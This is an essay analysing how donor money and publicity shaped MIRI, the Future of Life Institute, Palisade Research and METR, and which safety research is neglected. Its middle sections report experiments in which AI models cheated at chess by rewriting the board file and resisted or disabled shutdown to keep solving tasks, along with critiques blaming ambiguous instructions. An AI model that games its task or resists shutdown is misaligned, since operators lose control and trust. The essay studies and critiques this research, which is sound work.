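In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most new results internal unless its staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit. *2018 Update*, by Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, explains why. It describes MIRI's research as an attempt to clear up basic confusions, such as how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Progress on these might help people build more capable AI as well as safer AI, and it is hard to tell in advance which it will do. Researchers had therefore been avoiding ideas that might be dangerous to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where discussions were kept private.

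Soares also thought that researchers devote a lot of attention to how their work will look to others, and that MIRI would progress faster if it didn't have to justify its intuitions to a wide audience. MIRI was not trying to do outreach. He thought persuasion and field-building already made up most of the research people did out of concern about advanced AI, though he gave no figures.

He expected the policy to make fundraising harder, because donors would see less of MIRI's work. He said this and other drawbacks, including fewer recruits and less outside feedback, were why MIRI hadn't adopted the policy years earlier. By 2018, MIRI seemed less limited by funding, and outreach seemed less like one of its strengths, so the policy "now seems workable". MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) describes 2017 as its best fundraising year yet, thanks to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and donors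 from the booming cryptocurrency world. The need for donations had apparently been one reason to keep publishing, and MIRI published less once it had more money. This is the clearest sign of donor pressure in MIRI's history, and it came five years before the turn to publicity.

In Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018), Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called the group's decision to go silent useful, if only because others could learn from its consequences.

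### What the silence cost

One possible consequence is a fall in donations. MIRI's 2017 year-end appeal raised $2.5 million, and MIRI (2018) put the next year's total at $947,000. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports $601,000, against a target of $1 million.

| Appeal | Raised | Donors | Average per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $2,504,625 | 358 | $7,000 |
| 2018 | $946,981 | 345 | $2,700 |
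| 2019 | $601,120 | at least 259 | $2,300 |

The fall in donations from 2017 to 2018 probably had little to do with secrecy. Almost as many people gave, but the average gift fell by about 60%. In 2017 Vitalik Buterin had given $764,000 in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network he co-founded. The 2018 appeal also began within about a week of the new policy's announcement, which left little time for missing papers to put donors off.

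Secrecy better explains part of the next fall. Several donors told MIRI that they disagreed with the policy, or that they no longer had enough information to compare MIRI with other charities. A donor who accepts secrecy on trust can't easily tell important confidential research from no research at all.

But MIRI listed seven other possible causes and didn't know how much each one mattered:

- Ether was worth much less than in 2017, and some donors were waiting for the price to recover.
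- A change in US tax law had led some supporters to alter the size and timing of their gifts.
- MIRI had one matching opportunity in 2019, compared with three in 2018.
- One to four large donors usually have a strong effect on the total, and in 2019 nobody gave more than $100,000.
- MIRI had grown, so some donors may have thought an extra dollar would do less good there.
- Some supporters who used to earn money in order to donate it had gone to work on the problems directly.
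- MIRI had encouraged people to give sooner rather than later, which may have brought some gifts forward to 2017 and 2018.

The ether price helps explain why 2019 was worse than 2017, but MIRI didn't compare the 2019 price with the price in 2018. The number of donors fell by a quarter between 2018 and 2019, which would fit a loss of confidence among small donors. However, MIRI counted all anonymous donors as one person, and many more people gave anonymously in 2019.

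Even if secrecy caused the whole fall in donations between those two years, it cost MIRI about $346,000 in that appeal, less than 5% of what it spent in 2020. Professional funders were much more important. Open Philanthropy granted MIRI about $7.7 million in 2020, almost thirteen times what the 2019 appeal had raised. MIRI still published some theory then, but warned that its public work was unrepresentative of its research as a whole. Open Philanthropy's grantmakers could ask in private about its unpublished research.

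MIRI received two larger unexpected donations in May 2021. Its *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* describes a gift of cryptocurrency from an anonymous investor, which MIRI sold for $15.6 million. MIRI could spend up to $2.5 million of it in each of the next four years and the rest from 2025. Buterin then gave ether worth $4.4 million.

Both donors had given large sums in 2017, before the policy. They may have been relying on what they learned about MIRI when it was more open, and they gave in a currency whose earlier booms had also brought MIRI money. Their gifts are good evidence that an established group can stay quiet and still raise a great deal from people who trust it. A new group with nothing published would find this much harder.

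### Losing hope in the research

By then MIRI had given up on its main line of research. Its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports that the work it began in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither Soares nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They had been looking for a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align than modern machine learning, and progress was too slow given how soon they thought very powerful AI might arrive. Soares didn't know whether the problem was the theory, how MIRI had carried it out or the difficulty of the subject.

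Lack of money is unlikely to explain why MIRI lost hope in its main project. It had received about $6.4 million that year and chose not to run an appeal until its plans were more solid. It announced that the project had failed five months before the gifts of May 2021, so those gifts didn't cause the loss of hope either. A group trying to impress donors would also have had little reason to announce such a failure.

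This history is also relevant to whether public work displaces better work done in private. MIRI had given its researchers money, privacy and freedom from having to explain themselves, and they still didn't get the results they wanted. By the time MIRI cut back its technical research, its own leaders no longer believed in it. They could have been wrong, and the secrecy made it harder for outsiders to tell them so.

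MIRI didn't turn to publicity as soon as it lost hope. In December 2020, it was considering three options, none of which was a public campaign: hosting several research approaches, committing to an entirely new one, or reusing ideas from the old one.

MIRI turned towards publicity in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Its leaders had become even more pessimistic about technical solutions, and they found the public and policymakers more receptive to warnings about extinction than they had expected. An article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. One person at MIRI disagreed with the shift, arguing that in the medium to long term MIRI had more of an advantage over others in research.

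The enthusiastic response was evidence that warnings could change minds, which would be a good reason to issue more of them. It was also a reward, since attention can be attractive even to people who don't need money. MIRI has cited only the evidence when explaining its reasons, but the timing would be the same whether the evidence or the attention motivated it.

Fundraising seems to have played a smaller part. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected to have $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it hadn't run an appeal since 2019. It didn't know how many of its earlier funders would support communications and policy work. The new strategy might be easier to fund, because the argument was simpler and more people had heard of the danger, or it might be harder, in which case MIRI would have to scale back drastically. If MIRI had changed course to attract donors, it would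 probably have found out earlier whether they liked the new strategy. Still, MIRI knew its savings would run down eventually, and it had considered that a simpler message might attract more donations.

### A bestseller and an appeal

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. Interviews with them drew millions of views. That December, with reserves down to about $10 million, MIRI (2025) launched its first fundraising appeal in six years. The appeal prominently featured the book, the interviews and MIRI's meetings with policymakers, so MIRI was now using publicity to raise money, whatever its original reasons for seeking publicity.

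MIRI's 2025 fundraiser had modest results for a group that had just become famous. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from donors and $1.6 million from a Survival and Flourishing Fund matching grant. The $3.4 million total was MIRI's best ever for an appeal, but well short of the $6 million target. About 350 people gave, almost the same number as in 2017 and 2018, when few people outside the field had heard of MIRI. The 195 new donors gave about $685,000, or 38% of the $1.8 million. MIRI planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, and the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it had earned.

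Judging by those figures, publicity was a poor way to raise money from small donors, at least in its first year. Some of the new donors may give again. MIRI had also presumably lost some of its old donors during six years without an appeal, and cryptocurrency prices were down, as they had been in 2019.

Most of the money again came from large donors. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the appeal, and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. MIRI doesn't say why Moskovitz gave. He may have admired the book, but Open Philanthropy, which he and Cari Tuna largely fund, had also supported MIRI when it kept most of its research private. Concern about AI had grown a great deal since then, which could have brought in money whatever MIRI's strategy.

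It is therefore impossible to calculate how much money MIRI lost through secrecy or gained through fame. Secrecy did put off some donors, as their own complaints show, but that gives no reason to think that losing them drove MIRI towards publicity, since it had raised far more elsewhere in the meantime. It is also fairly certain that MIRI didn't abandon its research for lack of funds.

MIRI had become much more visible, but publicity did not make its work easy to judge, and it still asked donors for trust. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's outputs and budgets over several years. An employee, giving a personal view, replied that MIRI wanted donors who would back unusual experiments without exhaustive justification of each one. The employee said MIRI hoped to avoid "the trap of focusing only on clearly legible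 short chains" from action to result, and thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less to MIRI.

### The Future of Life Institute's windfall

The Future of Life Institute had even less need to please donors. ProPublica's collection of its tax filings, *Future Of Life Institute*, shows that it spent $469,000 in 2020 and received donations valued at $671 million in 2021. Losses of about $214 million on asset sales in 2021 and 2022 reduced that to roughly $457 million, nearly a thousand times what it spent in 2020.

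Almost all of this came from Buterin. *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI* (Malwa, 2026) reports that the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him a huge number of tokens without asking, so that they could advertise his ownership. He sold some and divided most of the rest between the institute and an Indian relief fund. He says he expected the institute to sell its share for $10 million to $25 million, but it raised around $500 million.

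The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes Buterin's gift as unconditional and as partly an endowment that helps guarantee the institute's independence. Individual and new donors gave the institute only $85,000 in 2024, when it spent about $17 million. According to its *Financial Statements*, it did no fundraising in 2025, and one donor supplied 99% of its revenue. That year it received $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related organisation whose board includes the institute's executive director. The accounts don't trace that money back to Buterin, but it probably comes largely from his gift, since the institute paid out $379 million in 2022 and still says it draws on an endowment.

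Buterin published his objections on X on 13 March 2026, after raising them privately several times. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires* quotes much of his statement. He wrote that the institute had shown him a plan in 2021 that covered biological, nuclear and AI risks, along with work to promote peace and help people find out what is true, but had since made cultural and political action its main method. He worried that large-scale, well-funded political action could easily produce solutions that were "both authoritarian and fragile", even if nobody intended that.

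His main example was biological weapons. He described the institute's approach as making AI models and DNA-synthesis machines refuse dangerous requests. Buterin thought people would get around such safeguards. Campaigners could then demand a ban on open-source AI, and after that support one trusted company's dominance over everyone else. He also objected that governments usually exempt their own national security agencies from regulation, though those agencies can be a source of the danger. But he praised the institute's research on preventing AI from concentrating power and its recent Pro-Human AI Declaration, which he saw as uniting people across political and national divides.

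According to Buterin, the Future of Life Institute's reason for the change was that AI was advancing quickly and somebody had to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. The institute didn't immediately reply when the news site CoinDesk asked for comment. On its finances page, it says that Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions, and that no donor influences its positions except Jaan Tallinn, who sits on its board.

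Buterin's description has some independent support. In December 2026, the Future of Life Institute's home page carried the slogan "Fighting for a human future" and listed four recent projects. Three were labelled as communications, and the fourth was an index that rates AI companies on safety. But a home page is designed for the public, so it probably overrepresents the institute's public-facing work.

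The institute's turn to publicity looks less dramatic in its accounts. It spent roughly $1.9 million on media and outreach in 2024, about 11% of its total spending. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications, but total spending had also risen sharply, so the share was still only about 13%. Grants to other charities were much larger in both years, growing from 49% to 58% of spending. The categories may not match exactly between the two years, and some of the grants and salaries may also have paid for campaigns. These figures can't show whether campaigning displaced research, since the institute could now afford much more of both.

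The institute plainly didn't change to please Buterin, since he disliked the change, and it had little financial reason to please anyone else. He had also given the whole gift at once. If he had spread it over ten years, the institute might have paid more attention to his private complaints.

### Wealth as a cause

Money may also have contributed by letting leaders do more of what they already thought worthwhile. A nonprofit that spends $469,000 a year can't run a $5.8 million communications programme. Buterin's gift made campaigning affordable, just as MIRI's good year in 2017 allowed it to choose secrecy. Funding affected what these organisations did, but this isn't agenda drift, because the leaders weren't changing their work to earn a reward.

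MIRI and the Future of Life Institute also gave similar reasons. Each thought AI was advancing too fast for slower methods, as we would expect if the same events had changed beliefs across the field. But the two cases are hardly independent. Tallinn sits on the institute's board and created the fund that supplied MIRI's matching grant, and Buterin gave millions to MIRI and much more to the institute. The two groups' leaders also belong to the same small field and could have persuaded one another.

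MIRI and the Future of Life Institute are also easy to notice because they became so public. A fair comparison would have to include rich organisations that stayed quiet, which would attract less attention, as well as groups that were short of money. If three of ten well-funded groups turned to publicity and six of ten poorly funded ones did, changed beliefs might account for three in each set, but fundraising pressure could still explain the other three poorer groups. MIRI and the Future of Life Institute would both be among the three well-funded groups, so we could understand their motives perfectly and still learn nothing about the poorer ones.

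## Do public demonstrations of AI risk make good research?

Palisade Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done research for an audience from the start, whereas MIRI and the Future of Life Institute took up publicity after years of other work. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* (2025), Palisade's research lead, Dmitrii Volkov, describes the job as building "demonstrations of AI risks for policymakers and the public". Visibility clearly influences what Palisade studies, since its staff say so, but it is less clear whether experiments chosen this way can be good research.

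### Models that cheated at chess

Palisade Research's chess experiment tested whether reasoning models, which companies train by trial and error to work through a problem at length before answering, would pursue goals relentlessly, even in ways people wouldn't want. *Help keep AI under human control*, Palisade's fundraising appeal from December 2025, says the staff expected that they would. The staff gave models control of a computer and told them to win against Stockfish, a chess program far too strong for them to beat by normal play. Some models edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. Others tried to replace their opponent, or used their own copy of Stockfish to choose moves.

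OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8%, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute. Models without this training, such as GPT-4o, cheated only after Palisade told them that normal play wouldn't work. *Time* ran an exclusive story on the result, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio cited it in a conference talk, on CNN and in his own *Time* article.

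Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 often cheated. But they point out that Palisade's definition of a hack also covered unexpected chess moves, on the theory that a model might be trying to confuse Stockfish. A model might also make unexpected moves because it plays chess badly.

An online critic objected to the word "hacking". Palisade had told the models to win, not to play well, and had invited them to look around a computer where nothing protected the game file. There was no tournament and no rule against editing the file, so a person might have taken the task for a puzzle with a trick answer. Defenders replied that this is specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task but not its intent. The critic has a point that "hacking" suggests a break-in, but the behaviour could still cause problems at work, where people give AI agents equally careless instructions.

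Broader tests have since supported Palisade's hypothesis. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of open-source models and found that reasoning training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. At those rates, a model that gamed 10% of tasks before the training would game 13% to 27% afterwards. Telling a model not to exploit a particular feature of its environment greatly reduced the behavior but didn't eliminate it. The chess result reflected a real tendency, but it took more than a year and a much less theatrical study to show how general that tendency was.

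### Models that interfered with being shut down

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes the fullest version of Palisade's other well-known experiment. The researchers asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems and to run a short command to fetch each new one. Partway through, they told each model that running the command again would switch it off. They counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still managed to answer later problems.

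The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers asked them to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted only 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interrupted its task, it still resisted 67% of the time. The rate fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

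*Nature*, the *Guardian*, CNN, CBS and Fox News all discussed the work, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned it in the *New York Times*. At a House hearing, Representative Scott Perry cited Palisade and said that AI had sometimes chosen to further its own goals over those of the people who wrote its code.

### Defiance or muddled instructions?

In July 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less dramatic explanation in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*. They argue that the models had two conflicting instructions and no clear way to rank them. The user wanted them to finish the maths problems and also to accept a shutdown that would stop them from finishing.

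They built a similar experiment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of five conditions:

| Condition | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown overrides all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
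| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Their strict measure counted a run as a failure if Gemini did anything except fetch the next problem immediately, even if it only tried to save its answers first. The 93% failure rate in the first condition therefore includes runs that weren't sabotage. In the second condition, some apparent failures may have been attempts to comply, because Gemini sometimes issued no command, reasoning that this was how to accept a shutdown.

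The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. The true rate of resistance could still be above zero despite a perfect score. But if Gemini resisted more than 0.3% of the time, 1,000 runs would have had at least a 95% chance of including at least one case.

In the last condition, all three models complied every time. A model trying to survive would have had just as much reason to resist after finishing its work as before. Gemini's written reasoning also suggests that survival was not the motive. In 89% of the failed runs in the second condition, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge.

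Palisade ran a follow-up with clearer instructions, which reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the experiment and confirmed that it worked less well than theirs. A Palisade employee has said that the pair's strongest wording also failed to remove all resistance when Palisade tried it on other models. Grok 4, which the pair hadn't tested, is the hardest case to explain as confusion, because it usually kept resisting after Palisade told it to comply even if that meant not completing its task.

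Palisade's staff agree that the models were mainly trying to finish their task, not to stay alive. Neither group's explanation fits Perry's account of machines with goals of their own, because the user gave the models their goal.

They disagree more about how worrying this is. A commenter on Rajamanoharan and Nanda's post pointed out that almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches you off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. A capable system could therefore work out on each new task that it should avoid shutdown. One of the two researchers replied that the danger is much easier to manage if the model obeys limits that people write into its instructions. Another commenter suggested training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt. If the model then resisted shutdown without conflicting instructions, ambiguity would be a much weaker explanation.

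Thorstad doubts that the experiment is much use as evidence about catastrophe, partly because nobody would have been harmed if the models had kept solving maths problems. He also argues that most of the resistance came from Grok 4, but this is true only when the instructions mention complying with a shutdown. When they didn't mention it, the three most capable models all resisted, and people who use AI agents won't always think to add that instruction.

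### What donors heard about it

Palisade Research's appeal described both experiments near the top, followed by a list of news outlets. It then mentioned Perry's remarks, briefings for members of Congress and officials, and 800,000 Instagram views in just over a month. Palisade had enough money to operate for about seven months, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had promised to match donations up to $1,133,000. If donations reached that amount, Palisade planned to hire two to four research engineers and two or three people for science communication, so between a third and three-fifths of the new hires would work in communication.

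Palisade evidently expected press coverage to appeal to donors, but it isn't clear that coverage brought in much of its money. Palisade Research's *Help us research catastrophic AI risks and tell the world*, one online page for the appeal, shows $52,667 raised. The appeal also invited larger donors to get in touch directly, so the total was probably higher. In May 2025, Palisade received $1,843,463 for general support, more than the whole match, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. The grant description in Good Ventures' *Palisade Research — General Support (2025)* (2025) is about hacking, deception and persuasion by AI and doesn't mention publicity. Open Philanthropy had also supported Palisade in June 2024, before either experiment made the news.

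According to a Palisade Research staff page, one employee also supports grantmaking at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so the fund had a way to learn about Palisade's work other than through publicity. The fund's conflict-of-interest rule limits the influence of such a connection, but the connection still makes it harder to tell whether publicity mattered.

Palisade's appeal to donors is less careful than its research. In the appeal, Palisade accurately repeats that some models disabled shutdown scripts even after explicit instructions not to, but it doesn't mention, as it does in its research paper, that clearer instructions stopped this in three leading models. It also says that the chess experiment used o1, whereas a member of staff has explained that an early preview of o1 cheated and the finished version didn't. These problems are minor compared with the main results, but they suggest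 that the pressure to impress donors may affect Palisade's summaries of its experiments more than its data.

### The lesson from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues see the same problem across research on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue goals their developers don't want. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes. Researchers lived with their animals, picked out the most impressive signs and enjoyed enormous press interest. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his sessions with a chimpanzee called Nim, counted what Nim signed and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the answers. Funders withdrew from the whole field after he published this evidence that the results had been exaggerated.

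They make four criticisms of the scheming research:

- It relies on anecdotes. A famous report described GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and pretending to be blind so that the worker would solve a test meant to keep out bots. Retellings often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for the model.
- It often lacks a hypothesis and a control group. An experiment in which models deliberately underperform after researchers tell them to may show only that they follow instructions.
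- It has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so a menacing story can do much of the work.
- It describes models in terms of beliefs and desires that the results don't establish.

The shutdown experiment avoids the first criticism, since Palisade reported rates for many models, but it is more exposed to the third. Summerfield and colleagues suggest a test in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but also learns that another is better. If the model wavered, its behavior would be formally similar to wavering over a shutdown, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

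The dessert test would help explain why models behave as they do, but it wouldn't show that the behaviour is harmless. An agent that disables its off switch because of muddled instructions still keeps running when someone tries to shut it down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda make a similar distinction. They think the shutdown result is better evidence of accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm, than of models with their own agenda.

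The fourth criticism also applies to newer work. Fortune (2026) quoted University of California researchers on models that acted to keep other models running. The researchers suggested that the cause might be an aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". That phrase makes a good headline, but using it attributes a motive to the models before anyone has ruled out imitation of human writing, which the article also mentions as a possible cause.

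Summerfield and colleagues don't claim that scheming is impossible. They praise the field for sharing its data and code, and they say that their criticisms don't apply to every study. They worry about bias mostly because the researchers form a small, close community, already expect dangerous AI, and study a subject that newspapers are eager to cover.

### A measurement that also became famous

Publicity doesn't have to depend on a frightening story. METR's best-known result is a measure of how long a task AI models can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. They fit a curve to the model's successes and failures:

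chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If h is one hour and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task and a 20% chance of completing a four-hour one.

Summerfield and colleagues cite an estimate that this length doubles about every seven months. At that pace, a one-hour horizon would become eight hours in 21 months. Journalists and officials can understand such a trend without knowing how researchers fitted the curve.

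If the next model did no better than the last on METR's measure, METR would publish a flatter line, and people would learn something important. A typical demonstration that fails to produce the alarming behaviour is much less likely to reach anyone outside the project. METR also gives each new model a test that earlier models took, and compares the results with human performance.

People often mistake the time horizon for how long a model can work unattended, or assume that the model is reliable on tasks of that length, when it fails half of them. The tasks used to measure it also have clearer goals than much ordinary work. The measure gets harder to maintain as models improve, because telling the best models apart requires tasks that take a skilled person days, and paying people to do enough of them is expensive. A very long time horizon may therefore rest on only a few tasks, and deserves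 less confidence than a short one.

METR refuses money from AI companies, but it still has an incentive to please donors who are worried about AI, some of whom might find a steep line on a graph more persuasive than a flat one. METR also applies a fixed method to every model, which is better protection against that incentive than refusing company money.

Palisade Research reports that many central results hadn't reached officials in Washington, and that its staff introduced officials to METR's trend. It also found that policymakers valued explanations of other people's work as well as of Palisade's own. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy of dividing up the work, since a group can specialise in showing research to officials without having to choose all its own experiments for their effect on an audience.

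### Choosing an experiment for its audience

One Palisade employee has openly described how the group picks its experiments. Staff explain the argument that AI could take over to people step by step, and note where listeners become sceptical or lose interest. In 2025 they held about 65 of these sessions with small groups of paid participants. After the sessions, they look for something a current model can do that illustrates a step people found hard to believe. The demonstration has to matter to Palisade's own account of the risk, make an impression on non-experts, and still seem fair to them once they know the details.

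The case for public demonstrations is that abstract arguments often fail to persuade people. In briefings, Palisade's staff used to show an AI solving graduate-level mathematics, but participants were unimpressed because they couldn't follow the problem. The staff switched to a simple cipher that participants could understand and first tried to solve themselves. After watching a model try one idea after another and solve it, people stopped objecting that AI can't really think.

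Critics worry that researchers will search until they find something that looks scary and then publish it. The more experiments a team tries, the more likely it is to find such a result. Suppose that 2% of the set-ups a team might think of would produce an alarming behaviour. A team that tries two has about a 4% chance of finding it, while a team that tries fifty has about a 64% chance. If the second team reported only the set-up that worked, it could describe the result accurately and still leave readers thinking that the behaviour is common.

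Palisade's staff say that they found shutdown resistance on roughly the second attempt, and they have published almost all of their exploratory runs. This is good evidence that they didn't search for long to get the result. Volkov also says that an outside service records every exchange with a model, so that nobody at Palisade can alter it later, and that one critic withdrew a viral attack on Palisade's work after seeing the data. Publicity seems to have made Palisade more careful here, because it expected hostile readers. But records can't settle what a result means, and Rajamanoharan and Nanda changed how people understood the experiment without finding a false number.

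The employee also said most of this research wouldn't change the views of Palisade's staff. If today's models couldn't copy themselves to other computers, for instance, the staff would expect later ones to do so. Such an experiment is closer to an illustration than a test, at least for the people running it. It can still inform an official who had assumed no model could copy itself, and making an obscure danger understandable can be worth paying for. But a donor who wants to know how likely an AI takeover is should expect to learn less from it.

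Palisade appears to have done some work that its staff didn't consider central. The employee said that they had spent a lot of time in 2025 on a robotics project for the Future of Life Institute that probably wouldn't demonstrate any core step of their argument. This may be the project behind Palisade's February 2026 report on shutdown resistance in a robot. The report shows that the behaviour can carry over to a physical machine, which a video conveys very well, but it does little to explain why models resist.

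Over a longer period, Palisade seems to have moved the other way. It started with demonstrations of many kinds of misuse, including open models with their safeguards removed and a browser extension that manipulated what people read. According to the employee, it has since concentrated on work relevant to losing control of AI. In its 2025 appeal, Palisade also concedes that behavioural experiments mostly prove that something can happen, and asks for money to study what drives models' behaviour by systematically varying their instructions, surroundings and versions. This research is harder to show to the public than a model cheating at chess, so asking donors to fund it suggests that Palisade isn't simply giving them more of what made it famous.

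### Telling a sound demonstration from a striking one

A demonstration can be both frightening and sound, so its effect on an audience is no guide to its quality. These questions would separate the two better, and the shutdown experiment shows how they work in practice:

| Question | Why it matters | The shutdown experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How many set-ups did the researchers try? | A long search can find rare behaviour and make it look common | Few, with nearly all trial runs public |
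| Did anyone test a dull explanation? | Confusion can look like defiance | Yes, and outsiders supplied the most telling control |
| Do other models do it too? | One odd model isn't a trend | Thirteen models, with very different rates |
| Could the result have changed the researchers' minds? | If not, it illustrates a belief they already held | Only partly |
| Does the public summary include the best objection? | Most people never read the paper | The paper does, but the appeal doesn't |

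The shutdown experiment does well by these standards on method and less well on presentation. Outsiders deserve some of the credit. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had reason to study the result because it was surprising and well known, and a participant in a course project later spent a week trying to reproduce it, as BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes. An obscure experiment with the same flaw might have gone uncorrected for years. But publicity spreads corrections less reliably than the original claim, especially when the organisation with the largest audience omits them.

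A funder could ask these questions before paying for a demonstration, and ask to see the planned press summary along with the methods. This would take little effort and catch problems that a check of the data alone would miss.

### After the real incidents

Staged experiments are most useful when there are no real incidents to cite, but TNW has now reported on a nonprofit that investigated rogue agents at OpenAI. Suppose an official once thought there was a 30% chance that an AI agent would ever act against its operators' wishes, and a good demonstration could raise that to 80%. If news of a real incident has already raised it to 95%, the same demonstration can add at most five points, but it takes engineers just as long to build.

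However, real incidents make poor experiments. They happen under conditions nobody chose, and the company involved usually controls the records. Investigators can't rerun an incident repeatedly with clearer instructions, the method Rajamanoharan and Nanda used to find their explanation. A laboratory version of a known incident could show whether its cause was a vague instruction, a flaw in training or something worse, which each need different remedies.

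Some dangers should also be studied before they occur outside a controlled test. Palisade Research plans to test whether models can obtain computing power and run copies of themselves on it, partly because policymakers find that risk "concrete and legible". Such a test could give a warning before a model did this on the open internet. A failed attempt would be worth publishing too, because it would show which obstacles still prevent it. By contrast, most officials would now learn little new from another experiment that shows only that a model can disobey.

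## Which research loses out because it is hard to show?

Demonstrations take up staff and money that could have gone to work few outsiders would notice. The work most likely to lose out seems to be conceptual and mathematical research, replications and null results, confidential advice, and long projects with little to report along the way. A group that does any of these has less to put in its year-end appeal. That gives us reason to expect displacement, but to show that it has happened, we would also need to know how much of this work there used to be, and nobody has counted most of it.

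### Four examples

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda is conceptual and mathematical. Kosoy and a few colleagues are trying to build a theory of intelligent agents that covers both people and AI systems, and to define what it would mean for two such agents to be aligned. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that the agenda has three full-time staff.

In 2025, a Google DeepMind team reported a null result. It found that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for picking out concepts inside an AI model, did poorly on practical tasks, and it then gave them lower priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's re-examination of the shutdown experiment came from the same company. Neither team had to persuade donors that learning what doesn't work was worth funding. A commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* recalls that cognitive neuroscientists wasted much effort on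 studies that others had already tried and never reported. Alignment researchers can post a failure online without a journal's approval, but the commenter suspects that they still report failures less often than successes.

Epoch AI's unpublished work for governments is an example of confidential advice.

The Alignment Research Center's work on "heuristic explanations" is a long project to explain mathematically what a neural network is doing, well enough to predict its behaviour at least as accurately as running it on many sample inputs would. This matters most for rare disasters. If a model does something catastrophic on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of catching it. The centre publishes partial results, but they mostly interest specialists. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older essay, doubts the whole approach because deep learning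 has advanced through experiments, not theory. MIRI's years of unpublished research were even harder for outsiders to follow.

### How many people do this work?

Only the theoretical work has usable staff counts. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, listed organisations that work on technical AI safety and estimated the staff of each. He gave each organisation one main subject, and adding up his entries gives these totals:

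| Main subject of the organisation | Staff in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of goal-directed systems) | 8 |
| Other theory (the Alignment Research Center) | 4 |
| Everything else | about 300 |

The two theory rows account for about 2% of the roughly 620 people. McAleese probably missed many researchers, especially in universities, and he lists one organisation twice. Even if he had missed four of every five theorists and nobody else, theory would account for only about 9% of the total.

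McAleese attributes ten people to MIRI's technical programme and treats it as having closed in 2024, which cut the number of people working on agent foundations from 18 to 8. He gives only one staff figure for each organisation, so these totals leave out any growth or shrinkage at the others. This is the largest recorded fall in theory staff, but it is poor evidence of pressure from donors because MIRI had lost hope in its main research while it still had plenty of money.

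Arb Research estimates how many people work on each research agenda, whoever employs them. Its estimates for eight theoretical agendas add up to between 14 and 73 staff, some of whom may be counted more than once. It estimates 50 to 100 for a single branch of interpretability, which monitors concepts inside models, and over 500 for "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour by training it on its own outputs. Most of those 500 work at AI companies and aren't paid by donors, so donors' preferences can't explain the biggest imbalance in the field. Arb also says that it mostly captures work that people can already write papers about, which would make theory look smaller than it is.

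Trends are harder to establish. McAleese estimates that technical staff doubled from about 300 in 2022 to 600 in 2025, while non-technical staff, who work on subjects such as policy and advocacy, rose from 100 to 500. The technical share of the field therefore fell from three-quarters to just over half. The figures don't show a clear trend even for evaluations, a large and popular area. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated more than 100 staff, and McAleese's entries for 2025 add up to 100, but the two used different methods.

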